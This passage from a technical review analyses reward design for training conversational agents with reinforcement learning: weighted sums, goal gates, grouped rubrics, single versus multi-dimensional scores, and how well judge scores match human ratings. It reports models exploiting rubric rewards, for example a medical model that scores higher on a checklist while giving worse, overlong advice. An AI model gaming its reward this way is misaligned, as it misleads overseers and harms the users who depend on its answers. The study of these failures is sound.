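Every weighted sum with positive weights allows compensation, in which a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another. Suppose goal, relationship and knowledge have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Conversation | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Weighted sum | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
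| Y | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Conversation X wins although the agent failed completely at its goal, which has the largest weight. A gate reverses the order by withholding the whole reward unless the goal score reaches a threshold, here 0.5:

$$R=\begin{cases}\sum_d w_d s_d & \text{if } s_{\text{goal}}\ge 0.5\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The gate slows learning early in training, when the policy often fails. If a model reaches its goal in 5% of conversations and GRPO compares conversations in groups of 16, then 44% of the groups contain no success. Every reward in such a group is 0, so the model learns nothing from it. A weighted sum would still give a pleasant failure a higher reward than a rude one.

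With a gate, small errors by the judge near the threshold can also change the reward a lot. A conversation with a goal score of 0.49 gets 0 and one with 0.51 gets the full weighted sum, although the judge may not be able to tell the two apart. Multiplying the weighted sum by the goal score removes the threshold. Conversation X still gets 0, and Conversation Y gets 0.8 × 0.47, or about 0.38. But when the goal score can only be 0 or 1, as in SocialRL's audit, multiplying gives the same result as a gate.

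Wang and colleagues list over-compromise as a remaining weakness of their trained models. They suggest "goal-floor constraints", which would presumably be a gate of this kind, but haven't tested them.

A gate can also go on something other than the goal, and that may work better. A gate is the natural way to enforce a minimum standard, such as following social rules and keeping secrets in SOTOPIA. If the judge caught the lie, a gate on false statements would give no reward to a seller who hid a car's accident, whatever price he got. But it would also give no reward to an honest seller whom the judge wrongly accused. For emotional support, a designer might put the gate on harm to the person seeking help, because if it were on the supporter's own goal, no other score could make up for failing that goal.

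### Criteria that must hold together

High scores can compensate for low ones in many more ways when a rubric has thirty criteria than when it has three dimensions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the harm this does to medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a weighted sum of criteria, then scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on each question's detailed rubric, the kind of score the training optimises. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

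Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in text.

This happens because a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink fluids may have the same weight, but the reminder is far easier to produce. The researchers checked this before training by editing the model's answers. Naming a checklist item with no analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

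A method called ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical protocol. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which voids the group if the answer does something like delay urgent care, whatever else the answer contains. A language model writes the groups once, before training starts.

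Grouping changes which improvements pay. Suppose a group contains three criteria for Ethan, and the policy currently meets them independently with these probabilities: a friendly tone 0.9, a mention of the group's need 0.9, and a concrete proposal 0.2. The expected reward from the group is its weight times the product of the three. The benefit of improving one criterion is therefore proportional to the product of the other two:

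$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_{\text{proposal}}}=w\times0.9\times0.9=0.81w,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_{\text{tone}}}=w\times0.9\times0.2=0.18w$$

With an equally weighted sum, improving the proposal would raise the reward as much as making the tone even friendlier. With the group, improving the proposal raises it four and a half times as much.

The table shows the medical results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs (apart from the untrained model).

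| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, all criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

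Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, while changing the weights did not help. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped (27.1), so length alone did not cause the harm in medicine. These results are strong evidence that the weighted sum caused part of it.

The evidence for requiring all criteria in a group to hold is much weaker, because partial credit did about as well. A judge that read the whole checklist and returned one score also did about as well, which weakens the case for separate scores. On science questions, however, the single score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to criteria that require real derivations and are too demanding for a judge to assess all at once.

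ProRubric recovers only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, and its answers are still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Because the reward adds up the group scores, a high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another. Putting everything into one group prevents this, but about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers then had identical rewards, which left GRPO with no differences to learn from. On a research benchmark where breadth is desirable, ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum (61.1 versus 62.9). The researchers did not measure the cost of the judge during training.

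None of these experiments involved a social task. They covered medicine, science, writing and general dialogue, and tested single responses rather than conversations with a partner who has a goal. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine (on a slightly different set of questions), 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. A social rubric that rewards easy gestures, such as thanking the partner or using their name, seems closer to the medical case than to the writing case.

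The method would be difficult to apply to single utterances, though. Ethan can mention the group's need in one turn, propose a timer in the next and soften the proposal with a joke in a third. A judge that required all three elements in every utterance would fail all three turns. It makes more sense to require them of the conversation as a whole, but then the reward has to be attributed to individual utterances again.

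Errors also compound as the number of separate verdicts grows. If the judge is right 90% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, a reply that meets three criteria passes all three only 73% of the time, and one that meets five passes all five only 59% of the time. ProRubric avoids this compounding by using a single verdict for each group.

### Prerequisites and neglected criteria

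Some criteria make sense only if the agent has met another one. "Benjamin accepts the time limit" is weak evidence of Ethan's skill if Ethan never proposed a limit, and something close to this happened in the untrained Ethan's conversation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a method by Can Lv and colleagues for such cases. They call credit given despite an unmet prerequisite "false credit propagation", and they suppress it with a graph of which criteria depend on which. For Ethan, the graph would link the acceptance to the proposal, so he would earn no credit for a limit that Benjamin set for himself.

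A graph is more precise than a group. In a group, failing any criterion cancels the credit for all of them, whereas a graph could withhold credit for the acceptance but still give Ethan credit for his friendly tone. However, somebody has to annotate the relations, which ProRubric doesn't need. That is manageable for a fixed rubric, but SocialRL's judge writes new criteria for every turn, so it would have to write a new graph each time and could make mistakes in it.

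The weights can also change during training, and Fan and colleagues mention several methods that adapt them. One simple rule would be to weight each criterion by how often the policy fails it, so that a criterion would count for little once the policy had mastered it. If the policy is friendly in 95% of its replies and makes a concrete proposal in 20%, the weights would be 0.05 and 0.80, and a proposal would count sixteen times as much as friendliness.

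This rule doesn't distinguish a neglected criterion from an impossible one. In the phone sale where the buyer wants to pay $454 and the seller wants $610, no agent can get both parties to their targets. A criterion that requires this would fail every time and receive the largest weight, even though it would never separate good replies from bad ones. The agent might also become less friendly once friendliness added almost nothing to the reward, then friendlier as its weight rose again, and then less friendly once more. The reward would still be a sum, so high enough scores on other criteria could still offset a failure on one.

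### What no choice of weights can reach

Even with perfect scores and carefully chosen weights, a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose an agent has three ways to handle a dispute, with these invented scores:

| Approach | Goal | Relationship | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Give in | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

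If the goal has weight *w* and the relationship has weight 1 − *w*, insisting gets a reward of 0.1 + 0.8*w*, giving in gets 0.9 − 0.8*w*, and the compromise always gets 0.45. For any *w*, the better of the two extremes gets at least 0.5, so the compromise is never the best choice. An optimiser would switch from giving in to insisting as *w* rose past one half.

The trade-off curve shows the best relationship score available at each goal score. If the curve bulges outwards, every point on it is optimal for some choice of weights, but if it has a dent (a non-convex region), no weights make the points inside the dent optimal. The compromise lies in such a dent, because the straight line between the two extremes passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the compromise on both scores.

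Non-linear rules can rank the compromise first. One such rule rewards the lower of the two scores. Another requires a relationship score of at least 0.4 and then maximises the goal score, which excludes insisting and ranks the compromise above giving in. Yu and colleagues mention research on non-linear rules but don't use one.

If only average scores matter, the weighted sum's low ranking of the compromise is justified, because an agent that chose at random between insisting and giving in, with equal odds, would average 0.5 on both dimensions, slightly better than the compromise. But each partner usually has only one conversation about a given dispute, so half of them would meet an agent that disregarded their wishes, and the rest would meet one that achieved almost nothing.

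## Does scoring several dimensions beat a single score?

Combining several scores is worthwhile only if it produces a better model than training on a single score. A fair test changes only the number of dimensions and keeps the base model, training data, algorithm, partner and number of rewarded utterances the same. Yu and colleagues come closest to running such a test.

### One dimension or three

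Five GRPO runs started from the same imitation-trained model, each with a different reward. All five rewards used direct attribution. Each trained model was tested on the hard scenarios, with ten pairs of characters per scenario. The imitation-trained model was the partner, and GPT-4o was the judge.

| Reward | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Goal, all 90 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 | 7.80 |
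| Believability | 6.93 | 2.66 | 4.56 | 7.94 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 | 7.76 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 | 8.11 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 | 8.33 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | 8.57 |

Training with the combined reward gives a goal score 0.60 higher than training with the goal-only reward, although the goal makes up only a third of the combined reward. This gain is larger than the 0.45 gain of goal-only training over imitation.

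The lead also held when Yu and colleagues repeated the test on the hard scenarios with four other models as the partner.

| Partner | Imitation only | Goal-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

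(The 7.75 and the 7.81 seem to be two figures for the same test.) The combined reward leads with every partner, though by only 0.10 with Claude. With Claude, the model's mean over all seven dimensions is also lower than after imitation alone (3.24 against 3.35). Goal-only training made the model worse than imitation with two of the five partners. When Yu and colleagues changed the judge rather than the partner, the combined reward led by 0.56 to 0.90.

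So this combined model is better than this goal-only model. It is less certain that the combined training method is better, because every row compares the same trained models, apparently from one training run each. Yu and colleagues' significance test doesn't resolve this, since it accounts for variation between conversations but not between training runs.

The runs with unequal weights give a rough idea of how much luck contributed to the 0.60 gain. If the weights hardly matter, all four runs with these three dimensions are roughly repeats of one another, and their average of 7.39 is less than 0.2 above the goal-only model. If the weights do matter, the 0.60 gain depends on one particular mixture of weights. In either case, a designer shouldn't count on a gain that large.

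The combined model also produces longer utterances, averaging 77 words, against 52 for the goal-only model and 37 for the model after imitation training. Longer utterances may contain better offers, or GPT-4o may score them higher just for being longer. Without a comparison at equal length, nobody can tell how much of the combined model's lead comes from length alone.

### Why rewarding friendliness helps with the goal

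The relationship-only model reaches its goal as well as the goal-only model on the hard scenarios and slightly better across all 90, probably because partners agree more readily with an agent they like. But goal-only training left the relationship score at 2.49, the same as after imitation, so it seems a model can win agreement without being liked more. The unchanged score contradicts Yu and colleagues' claim that optimising each dimension also improves the others.

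Part of the gain may also have nothing to do with friendliness. Yu and colleagues say believability has little to do with reaching the goal, yet rewarding it alone raised the goal score by 0.17, so it serves as a rough control. If training on any utterance labels raises the score by about 0.17, or if 0.17 is just noise, only about 0.31 of the relationship reward's 0.48 gain is left to explain.

In the table, the relationship-only model has the best relationship score and the knowledge-only model has the best knowledge score, but the goal-only model doesn't have the best goal score. Perhaps the goal labels are poor training data. Yu and colleagues instruct the judge to avoid giving the top goal rating to more than one utterance, and to give no more than 1 out of 3 once the agent has achieved its goal. They set no such limits for relationship ratings. In Ethan's conversation, the timer proposal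 and little else might get a high goal rating, while the thanks and the joke could also get high relationship ratings. A model would then learn more per conversation from the relationship labels. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by relaxing the limits on the goal labels and training again.

The partner could also matter, since an imitation-trained 7-billion-parameter model may give in to anyone pleasant. Yu and colleagues report no relationship-only results with a tougher partner.

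### Three explanations and an awkward test

Yu and colleagues offer three reasons why combining dimensions works: the dimensions carry complementary information, averaging them gives a more stable label, and the extra dimensions keep the policy from overfitting to one objective.

The paper argues that the dimensions provide complementary information because they correlate only moderately. The combined model also keeps most of the specialists' gains, scoring 3.41 on relationship against the specialist's 3.61, and 5.53 on knowledge against 6.06. So it did learn all three dimensions, but this doesn't establish why it reaches its goal more often. The paper has no runs trained on just goal plus relationship or goal plus knowledge, which would show which addition helps.

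The argument about steadier labels relies on unrelated errors partly cancelling out, as they do in an average of several pass-or-fail verdicts. Three independent ratings of the goal alone would work just as well, so the argument supports collecting more ratings rather than scoring more dimensions.

As evidence, Yu and colleagues show that the combined reward has a narrower and smoother distribution than any single dimension. Averaging almost any three scores narrows the distribution, even when the average is less informative than one of them. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group, which removes the difference in scale.

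The best-of-N test is more relevant. In it, a reward model only chooses among the imitation-trained model's candidate replies, so a reward model trained on better labels should choose better replies.

| Reward model that chooses | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| Relationship | 6.83 | 2.86 | 4.14 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 6.85 | 2.48 | 3.86 |
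| Goal | 6.97 | 2.44 | 4.13 |
| Believability | 7.01 | 2.61 | 4.17 |
| Knowledge | 7.04 | 2.61 | 4.49 |

The combined reward model chooses no better than the goal-only one, and only slightly better than chance. It doesn't improve the relationship either, although that makes up a third of what it learned to predict. The differences in the goal column are small enough to be noise, since the believability-only model beats the goal-only one there, so I wouldn't conclude that combining does harm.

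 But the test gives no support to the claim that combined labels produce a better reward model.

Equal results in the best-of-N test don't rule out the overfitting explanation. Over thousands of updates, training pushes a policy towards replies that its reward model overrates. With a goal-only reward model, these might be replies that talk as if the partner had already agreed. If the relationship labels mark such replies down, the combined reward favours them less. The best-of-N test hardly exposes these errors because it only chooses among a handful of ordinary replies, so two reward models can perform equally well in it and still train different policies. Yu and colleagues' training curves fit this explanation, since the goal score settles later with the combined reward than with the goal alone. But there is only one curve per reward, so the difference could also be due to chance.

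### Leaving out one dimension at a time

Wang and colleagues remove one of SocialRL's six dimensions and train again, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the partner.

| Dimension removed | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Turn quality | 63.1% | 0.481 |
| Contextual coherence | 62.6% | 0.472 |
| Persona consistency | 62.0% | 0.456 |
| Relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
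| Strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| All six (outcome reward only) | 53.2% | 0.460 |

Strategic positioning matters almost as much for the goal as goal advancement does. Without relational attunement, the relationship score is lower than with no process rewards at all. Rewarding progress toward the goal at every turn without considering the partner's reaction apparently does some damage to the relationship, which is fairly direct support for scoring the relationship separately.

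Together, the six process rewards raise the goal score by 10.1 percentage points, but the losses from removing each one separately sum to 18.9. Removing goal advancement alone lowers the score by 8.0 points, nearly as much as removing all six. The dimensions evidently depend on one another, so it makes no sense to credit each with a fixed share of the gain.

Turn quality, coherence and persona consistency seem dispensable for the goal score. Removing any one of them lowers it by 0.2 to 1.3 points, while repeated tests of the full model vary by about half a point. The relationship score changes by more than the variation between tests. The caveat about single training runs applies here too.

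These results seem to conflict with the success of Yu and colleagues' relationship-only reward. In SocialRL, the five dimensions other than goal advancement raise goal achievement by only 2.1 points, even though they include relational attunement. This may be because GPT-5.5 responds less to friendliness than an imitation-trained model does. The goal scores also differ. Friendliness can earn partial credit on Yu and colleagues' 0-to-10 scale, but SocialRL's audit gives no credit without a confirmed agreement.

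The leave-one-out experiment is well controlled, but it compares six dimensions with five. Comparing six dimensions with a single score would require a model trained on goal advancement alone. The published runs are compatible with that model reaching 62%, which would mean the other five dimensions add little to goal achievement, or 55%, which would mean they are essential.

### More dimensions or more frequent feedback

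The last row of the table doesn't isolate the effect of using six scores instead of one, because removing all the process rewards takes away both the six dimensions and any feedback before the end of the conversation. The percentages and the 0-to-10 scores come from different tests, so they can be compared only within each method.

| Run | Separate feedback for each utterance? | Dimensions | Goal |
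|---|---|---|---|
| SocialRL, outcome reward only | No | One | 53.2% |
| SocialRL, full reward | Yes | Six, plus the outcome | 63.3% |
| SOTOPIA-RL, uniform attribution | No | One | 5.61 |
| SOTOPIA-RL, direct attribution | Yes | One | 7.21 |
| SOTOPIA-RL, direct attribution | Yes | Three | 7.81 |

Yu and colleagues' experiments on SOTOPIA-RL separate the effect of scoring utterances individually from the effect of adding dimensions, which SocialRL's experiments do not. Giving utterances different scores adds 1.60, and the extra dimensions add another 0.60, or less if that run scored high by chance. If SocialRL is similar, most of its 10-point gain comes from more frequent feedback.

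Feedback frequency can't fully explain the gains, because the SocialRL run without goal advancement still included feedback on every utterance and gained only 2.1 points. The content of the feedback clearly matters too. This supports including the right dimension, but a single well-chosen score could also do that.

### SocialRL across models and partners

Wang and colleagues' main results compare trained models with untrained ones, so they test the whole method and provide little evidence about the effect of the number of dimensions. The researchers trained four small models and tested each with four partners. One test set consisted of 259 held-out scenarios from SOTOPIA-π, a larger collection in SOTOPIA's style. The table gives averages over the four partners.

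| Model | SOTOPIA-π goal, before and after | SOTOPIA-π relationship, before and after | Hard scenarios, goal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3%, 52.3% | 0.311, 0.358 | 4.55, 5.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8%, 54.7% | 0.151, 0.206 | 6.68, 7.07 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 52.4%, 59.6% | 0.239, 0.341 | 6.72, 6.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.5%, 52.3% | −0.093, 0.134 | 5.82, 6.67 |

The averages all improve, as they do on SOTOPIA's full set of 90 scenarios and on AgentSense, a set of multi-character scenarios drawn from film and television scripts. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2 percentage points in the goal score across the four test sets, counting one point on the 0-to-10 scale as ten percentage points. Without Gemma-3-4B, which started far behind on SOTOPIA-π, the average gain is 6.4 percentage points.

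Some individual pairings got worse. On SOTOPIA's own scenarios, the goal score fell in five of 32.

| Scenarios | Model | Partner | Goal, before and after | Relationship, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-5.5 | 7.05, 6.22 | −0.12, 0.39 |
| Hard | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.5 | 6.58, 5.94 | −0.07, 0.26 |
| All 90 | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.5 | 7.68, 7.19 | 1.28, 1.43 |
| Hard | LLaMA3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 6.46, 6.09 | 1.61, 1.70 |
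| Hard | LLaMA3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29, 7.17 | 2.24, 2.23 |

The last drop is small enough to be noise. In the other four cases, the relationship improved while the goal score fell, which looks like the over-compromise that Wang and colleagues list among the method's weaknesses. Three of the four involve GPT-5.5, the strongest partner. A reward for rapport may teach a model to settle too early against a partner that is slow to concede.

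### An outside check on the three-dimension reward

Wang and colleagues independently re-implemented SOTOPIA-RL. Averaged over the four partners on SOTOPIA-π, their model reached its goal in 48.6% of conversations, up from 42.3% before training, but its relationship score fell from 0.311 to 0.260.

Most of the goal gain came from imitation, which reached 47.4% on its own. Reinforcement learning with the three-dimension reward added 1.2 points but lowered the relationship score from 0.292 to 0.260. That is a poor result when relationship makes up a third of the reward, although Wang and colleagues measure only how much the partner likes the agent, while Yu and colleagues' labels also cover reputation and status.

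The partner again makes a large difference. On the hard scenarios with an untrained Qwen2.5-7B as the partner, the re-implemented method beat imitation by 1.75 points on the goal score, a larger gain than Yu and colleagues reported. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, the method scored 0.77 points below imitation.

The figures may somewhat understate how well the method works, because a competing team has little reason to tune it carefully. They also don't include a goal-only version for comparison. If the three-dimension reward does poorly with a strong partner, a goal-only reward might do worse, as it did with DeepSeek-V3 in Yu and colleagues' own test.

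### What a single score can achieve

Training on a single score can work, although outcome-only training had almost no effect in SocialRL and uniform attribution did harm in SOTOPIA-RL. Wang, Chong and colleagues report results for a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by GRPO with goal completion as its only reward. With GPT-4o as partner and judge, its score rose from 5.90 to 6.74 on the hard scenarios and from 6.71 to 8.13 on all 90.

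The paper's own agent, which writes a strategy before each response, does even better. The table shows this agent's results on the same test, averaged over four runs.

| Training | Goal, hard scenarios | Goal, all 90 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 6.74 |
| Imitation | 7.11 | 8.27 |
| Imitation, then goal-only reward | 7.23 | 8.56 |
| Imitation, then full reward | 7.65 | 8.78 |

When trained with a goal-only reward, the agent matches the goal scores of 7.17 and 8.31 that Yu and colleagues report for a three-dimensional reward, with the same partner and judge. The comparison isn't controlled, because this agent thinks and plans before it speaks and had already reached 7.11 through imitation. But it does show that a designer can reach the same goal score without scoring extra dimensions.

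The full reward, however, combines the goal score with the strategy and non-repetition rewards. It beats the goal-only version by 0.42 on the hard scenarios. (The paper's text gives the gain as 0.21, which is closer to the difference on all 90 scenarios.) So several signals beat one here too, but none of the added ones measures how the conversation affected the partner.

Removing the reward for a strategy's predicted outcome was one of the two most damaging ablations. For this reward, a judge predicts how both parties would behave if the agent carried out the strategy. Without it, the goal score fell from 7.63 to 7.20 and the relationship score from 3.40 to 2.96, even though no part of the reward scores the relationship. Considering how the other person will react seems to partly substitute for a relationship dimension. Removing the non-repetition reward lowered the goal score by only 0.04.

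In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one model plays every participant in a conversation and learns from rewards that arrive only at the end. Jiang and colleagues report that empathy, persuasion and compromise emerge from this training in SOTOPIA, and that practice at the competitive party game Werewolf can also encourage collaboration. This is evidence against the claim that social skills require feedback on every utterance. Self-play could also make a relationship score less necessary, because if the rewards cover every participant's goal, a model that bullies its partner lowers its own reward in the other role. But the emergence of empathy does not show that end-of-conversation rewards work better than a multi-dimensional one.

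For emotional support, a single score may be the natural choice. In *RLVER* (2025), Peisong Wang and colleagues train a model to comfort a simulated user whose emotional state is a number that changes after each reply. The final number is the reward. With PPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark that scores models with the same kind of simulated user. This reward measures how the other person feels, which SOTOPIA's dimensions largely leave out. But it counts anything that cheers the simulated user up as success, including advice a real person would regret taking. *RLVER* doesn't compare its reward with a multi-dimensional one, and the size of the gain is hard to interpret because the benchmark is so similar to the training setup.

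### A rubric against an overall rating

Each single score in these social experiments covers only one aspect of a conversation, such as the goal or the user's mood. None of the experiments compares separate dimensions with the most obvious alternative, a judge that considers every aspect and gives one overall score.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) compared scoring on several criteria with giving a single score, though on medical and scientific questions rather than social tasks. A language model wrote a checklist of criteria for each question, and the model being trained was rewarded according to that checklist. On a medical benchmark, the best checklist-based reward did roughly 30% better, in relative terms, than a judge that rated each answer on a numerical scale.

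This is good evidence for rubrics but weaker evidence for separate scores. The checklists drew on expert reference answers, so the judge with a rubric also had more information. When the overall judge could see a reference answer too, most of the advantage disappeared. The best rubric reward came from having the judge read the whole checklist and return one number, much like the single checklist score that nearly matched ProRubric in medicine. A judge seems to benefit from being told what to look for, whether or not it scores each item separately.

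## Do the scores agree with human judgement?

Nearly all the gains researchers report from social training are in a judge's scores, and people might not see the same gains. People may disagree with one another, which leaves no clear human verdict for the judge to match. Even where people agree, the judge may rank conversations differently, or match their rankings well on the goal but poorly on the relationship. A judge that ranks conversations much as people do can still be wrong about how much better one model is than another.

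### How far people agree with one another

Zhou and colleagues checked SOTOPIA's scores against human ratings in 2023, when GPT-4 was the judge. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to score 222 episodes on all seven dimensions, with two workers per episode. The workers could read both characters' full goals and backgrounds, but they didn't know whether a person or a model had played a character. (In 42 of the episodes, at least one player was a person.)

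To measure agreement, the researchers merged each eleven-point scale into five bins and calculated kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-1/5}{1-1/5}$$

Here *P* is how often two raters choose the same bin, and 1/5 is how often they would if both chose at random. The overall kappa was 0.503, which means two raters chose the same bin about 60% of the time. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published kappas in the same way.

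| Dimension | Kappa | Same bin |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | 0.95 | 96% |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 80% |
| Material benefits | 0.71 | 77% |
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 51% |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 49% |
| Believability | 0.20 | 36% |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 33% |

Agreement is lowest on the relationship dimension. Two people who read the same conversation put it in the same fifth of the relationship scale only a third of the time. This is awkward for multi-dimensional rewards because relationship is the dimension designers most often add to the goal.

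The figure for secrets is less impressive than it looks because most characters reveal no secrets, so most scores should be 0. Two raters who each flagged a random 2% of conversations as leaks would also agree 96% of the time, and their kappa under this formula would be 0.95.

Agreement would probably be lower among people in general. Zhou and colleagues accepted only 43 of 235 workers and rejected those whose ratings correlated poorly with the researchers' own. They also reviewed the written reasons behind the ratings with the lowest agreement, and commissioned new ratings where the reasons ignored the guidelines. These checks are a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but they may also exclude people who honestly see a conversation differently.

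### Where GPT-4 matched people in 2023

GPT-4 scored the same episodes using the same basic instructions. Zhou and colleagues compared its scores with the average human score using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Dimension | Correlation, models playing | Correlation, people playing |
|---|---|---|
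| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.22 | None given |

GPT-4's scores agreed fairly well with human scores for goals but poorly for knowledge. Squaring the correlations shows that GPT-4's scores accounted for about half of the variation in human scores for goals, but only 11% for knowledge. Knowledge makes up a third of the reward that Yu and colleagues later used, although their judge was the newer GPT-4o.

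The correlation for relationship can be this high even though two people rarely chose the same bin. If one rater always scores two points higher than another, they seldom agree exactly but still put the conversations in the same order. A constant difference like this lowers kappa but doesn't affect correlation.

GPT-4 usually gave higher scores than human raters did. The next table compares the average scores each gave to three models. The two sets of averages don't cover exactly the same conversations, because people rated only a sample.

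| Dimension | GPT-4 (judge, people) | GPT-3.5 (judge, people) | Llama-2 (judge, people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62, 7.30 | 6.45, 5.19 | 5.38, 4.27 |
| Believability | 9.28, 7.63 | 9.15, 6.80 | 8.10, 4.28 |
| Relationship | 1.94, 1.86 | 1.23, 1.32 | 0.91, 0.96 |
| Secret | −0.14, −0.27 | −0.08, −0.18 | −0.14, −0.37 |
| Social rules | −0.07, −0.36 | −0.08, −0.59 | −0.11, −0.67 |

On social rules, people took off five to seven times as many points as the judge did. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4's scores with the range between the lowest and highest human score for each conversation. On most dimensions, GPT-4's scores usually fell within or close to that range, but on secrets and social rules they were often well above it. If GPT-4o is similarly lenient, the fall in the secret score during Yu and colleagues' training may understate how much more secret information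 their model revealed.

The gaps between models were also smaller in the judge's scores than in human scores. GPT-4 led Llama-2 by 2.24 points on the goal and 1.18 on believability according to the judge, but by 3.03 and 3.35 according to people. So a judge's errors don't always exaggerate an improvement. As the judge, GPT-4 doesn't seem to have favoured its own conversations on the goal, since it overrated itself by 0.32 points and the other two models by more than a point.

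Telling the judge more precisely what the numbers mean did not improve its agreement with human ratings. Zhou and colleagues gave it a description for each part of a scale (a relationship score from −5 to −3, for instance, meant growing conflict, misunderstanding or detachment). The correlations for goal and knowledge stayed the same, believability fell from 0.45 to 0.35, and social rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59. The rarity of violations probably contributed to that negative correlation. Changing the judge mattered much more. With Llama-2 as the judge, the correlations were only 0.24 for goal and 0.11 for relationship.

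### Rating single utterances

Yu and colleagues use GPT-4o for a harder task, rating how much each utterance contributed to the outcome. To check these ratings, they had four people independently rate every utterance in 20 episodes. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, and correlations between GPT-4o and each person ranged from 0.64 to 0.77.

The average correlation is 0.82 between two people and 0.71 between a person and GPT-4o. A fairer comparison sets each rater against the average of the others, because averaging removes some individual quirks. Based on the published correlations, GPT-4o would correlate at about 0.76 with the average of all four people, if each person's scores were first put on the same scale. The least typical person would correlate at about 0.79 with the average of the other three. GPT-4o therefore agrees with the human raters slightly less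 than the least typical person does, which is respectable.

A high correlation with human ratings across whole episodes doesn't show that the judge, or the reward model trained on its ratings, can distinguish a good offer from a slightly better one. A judge will have a decent correlation if it gets easy cases right, such as rating "goodnight" as less important than an offer. But during training, GRPO compares replies to the same point in the same conversation, and many of these may be similar offers.

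Yu and colleagues argue that the utterance ratings don't strictly need to match human ones, because they are only an intermediate step. For them, the test is whether people and judges both find the trained model better. This is a fair argument, but it depends heavily on how people rate the trained model.

### A gain that people barely saw

To check this, Yu and colleagues had four internal annotators score 28 conversations from each of three trained models. Two annotators scored each conversation without knowing which method had produced it, and the paper reports their goal scores. The first model in the table comes from SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method in which the model imitates conversations generated by GPT-4-family models and then learns from its own best ones.

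| Training | GPT-4o | People | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Goal-only reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

The goal-only reward improves on SOTOPIA-π by almost the same amount in GPT-4o's scores (0.37) and the annotators' scores (0.39). Replacing it with the combined reward, which scores several dimensions, adds another 0.60 in GPT-4o's scores but only 0.09 in the annotators' scores.

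It would be a mistake to conclude that the extra dimensions achieved nothing, because 28 conversations per model can't show that. Suppose human goal scores vary from one conversation to the next with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 10 but is an assumption. The standard error of the difference between two models is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.5^2}{28}+\frac{2.5^2}{28}}\approx0.67$$

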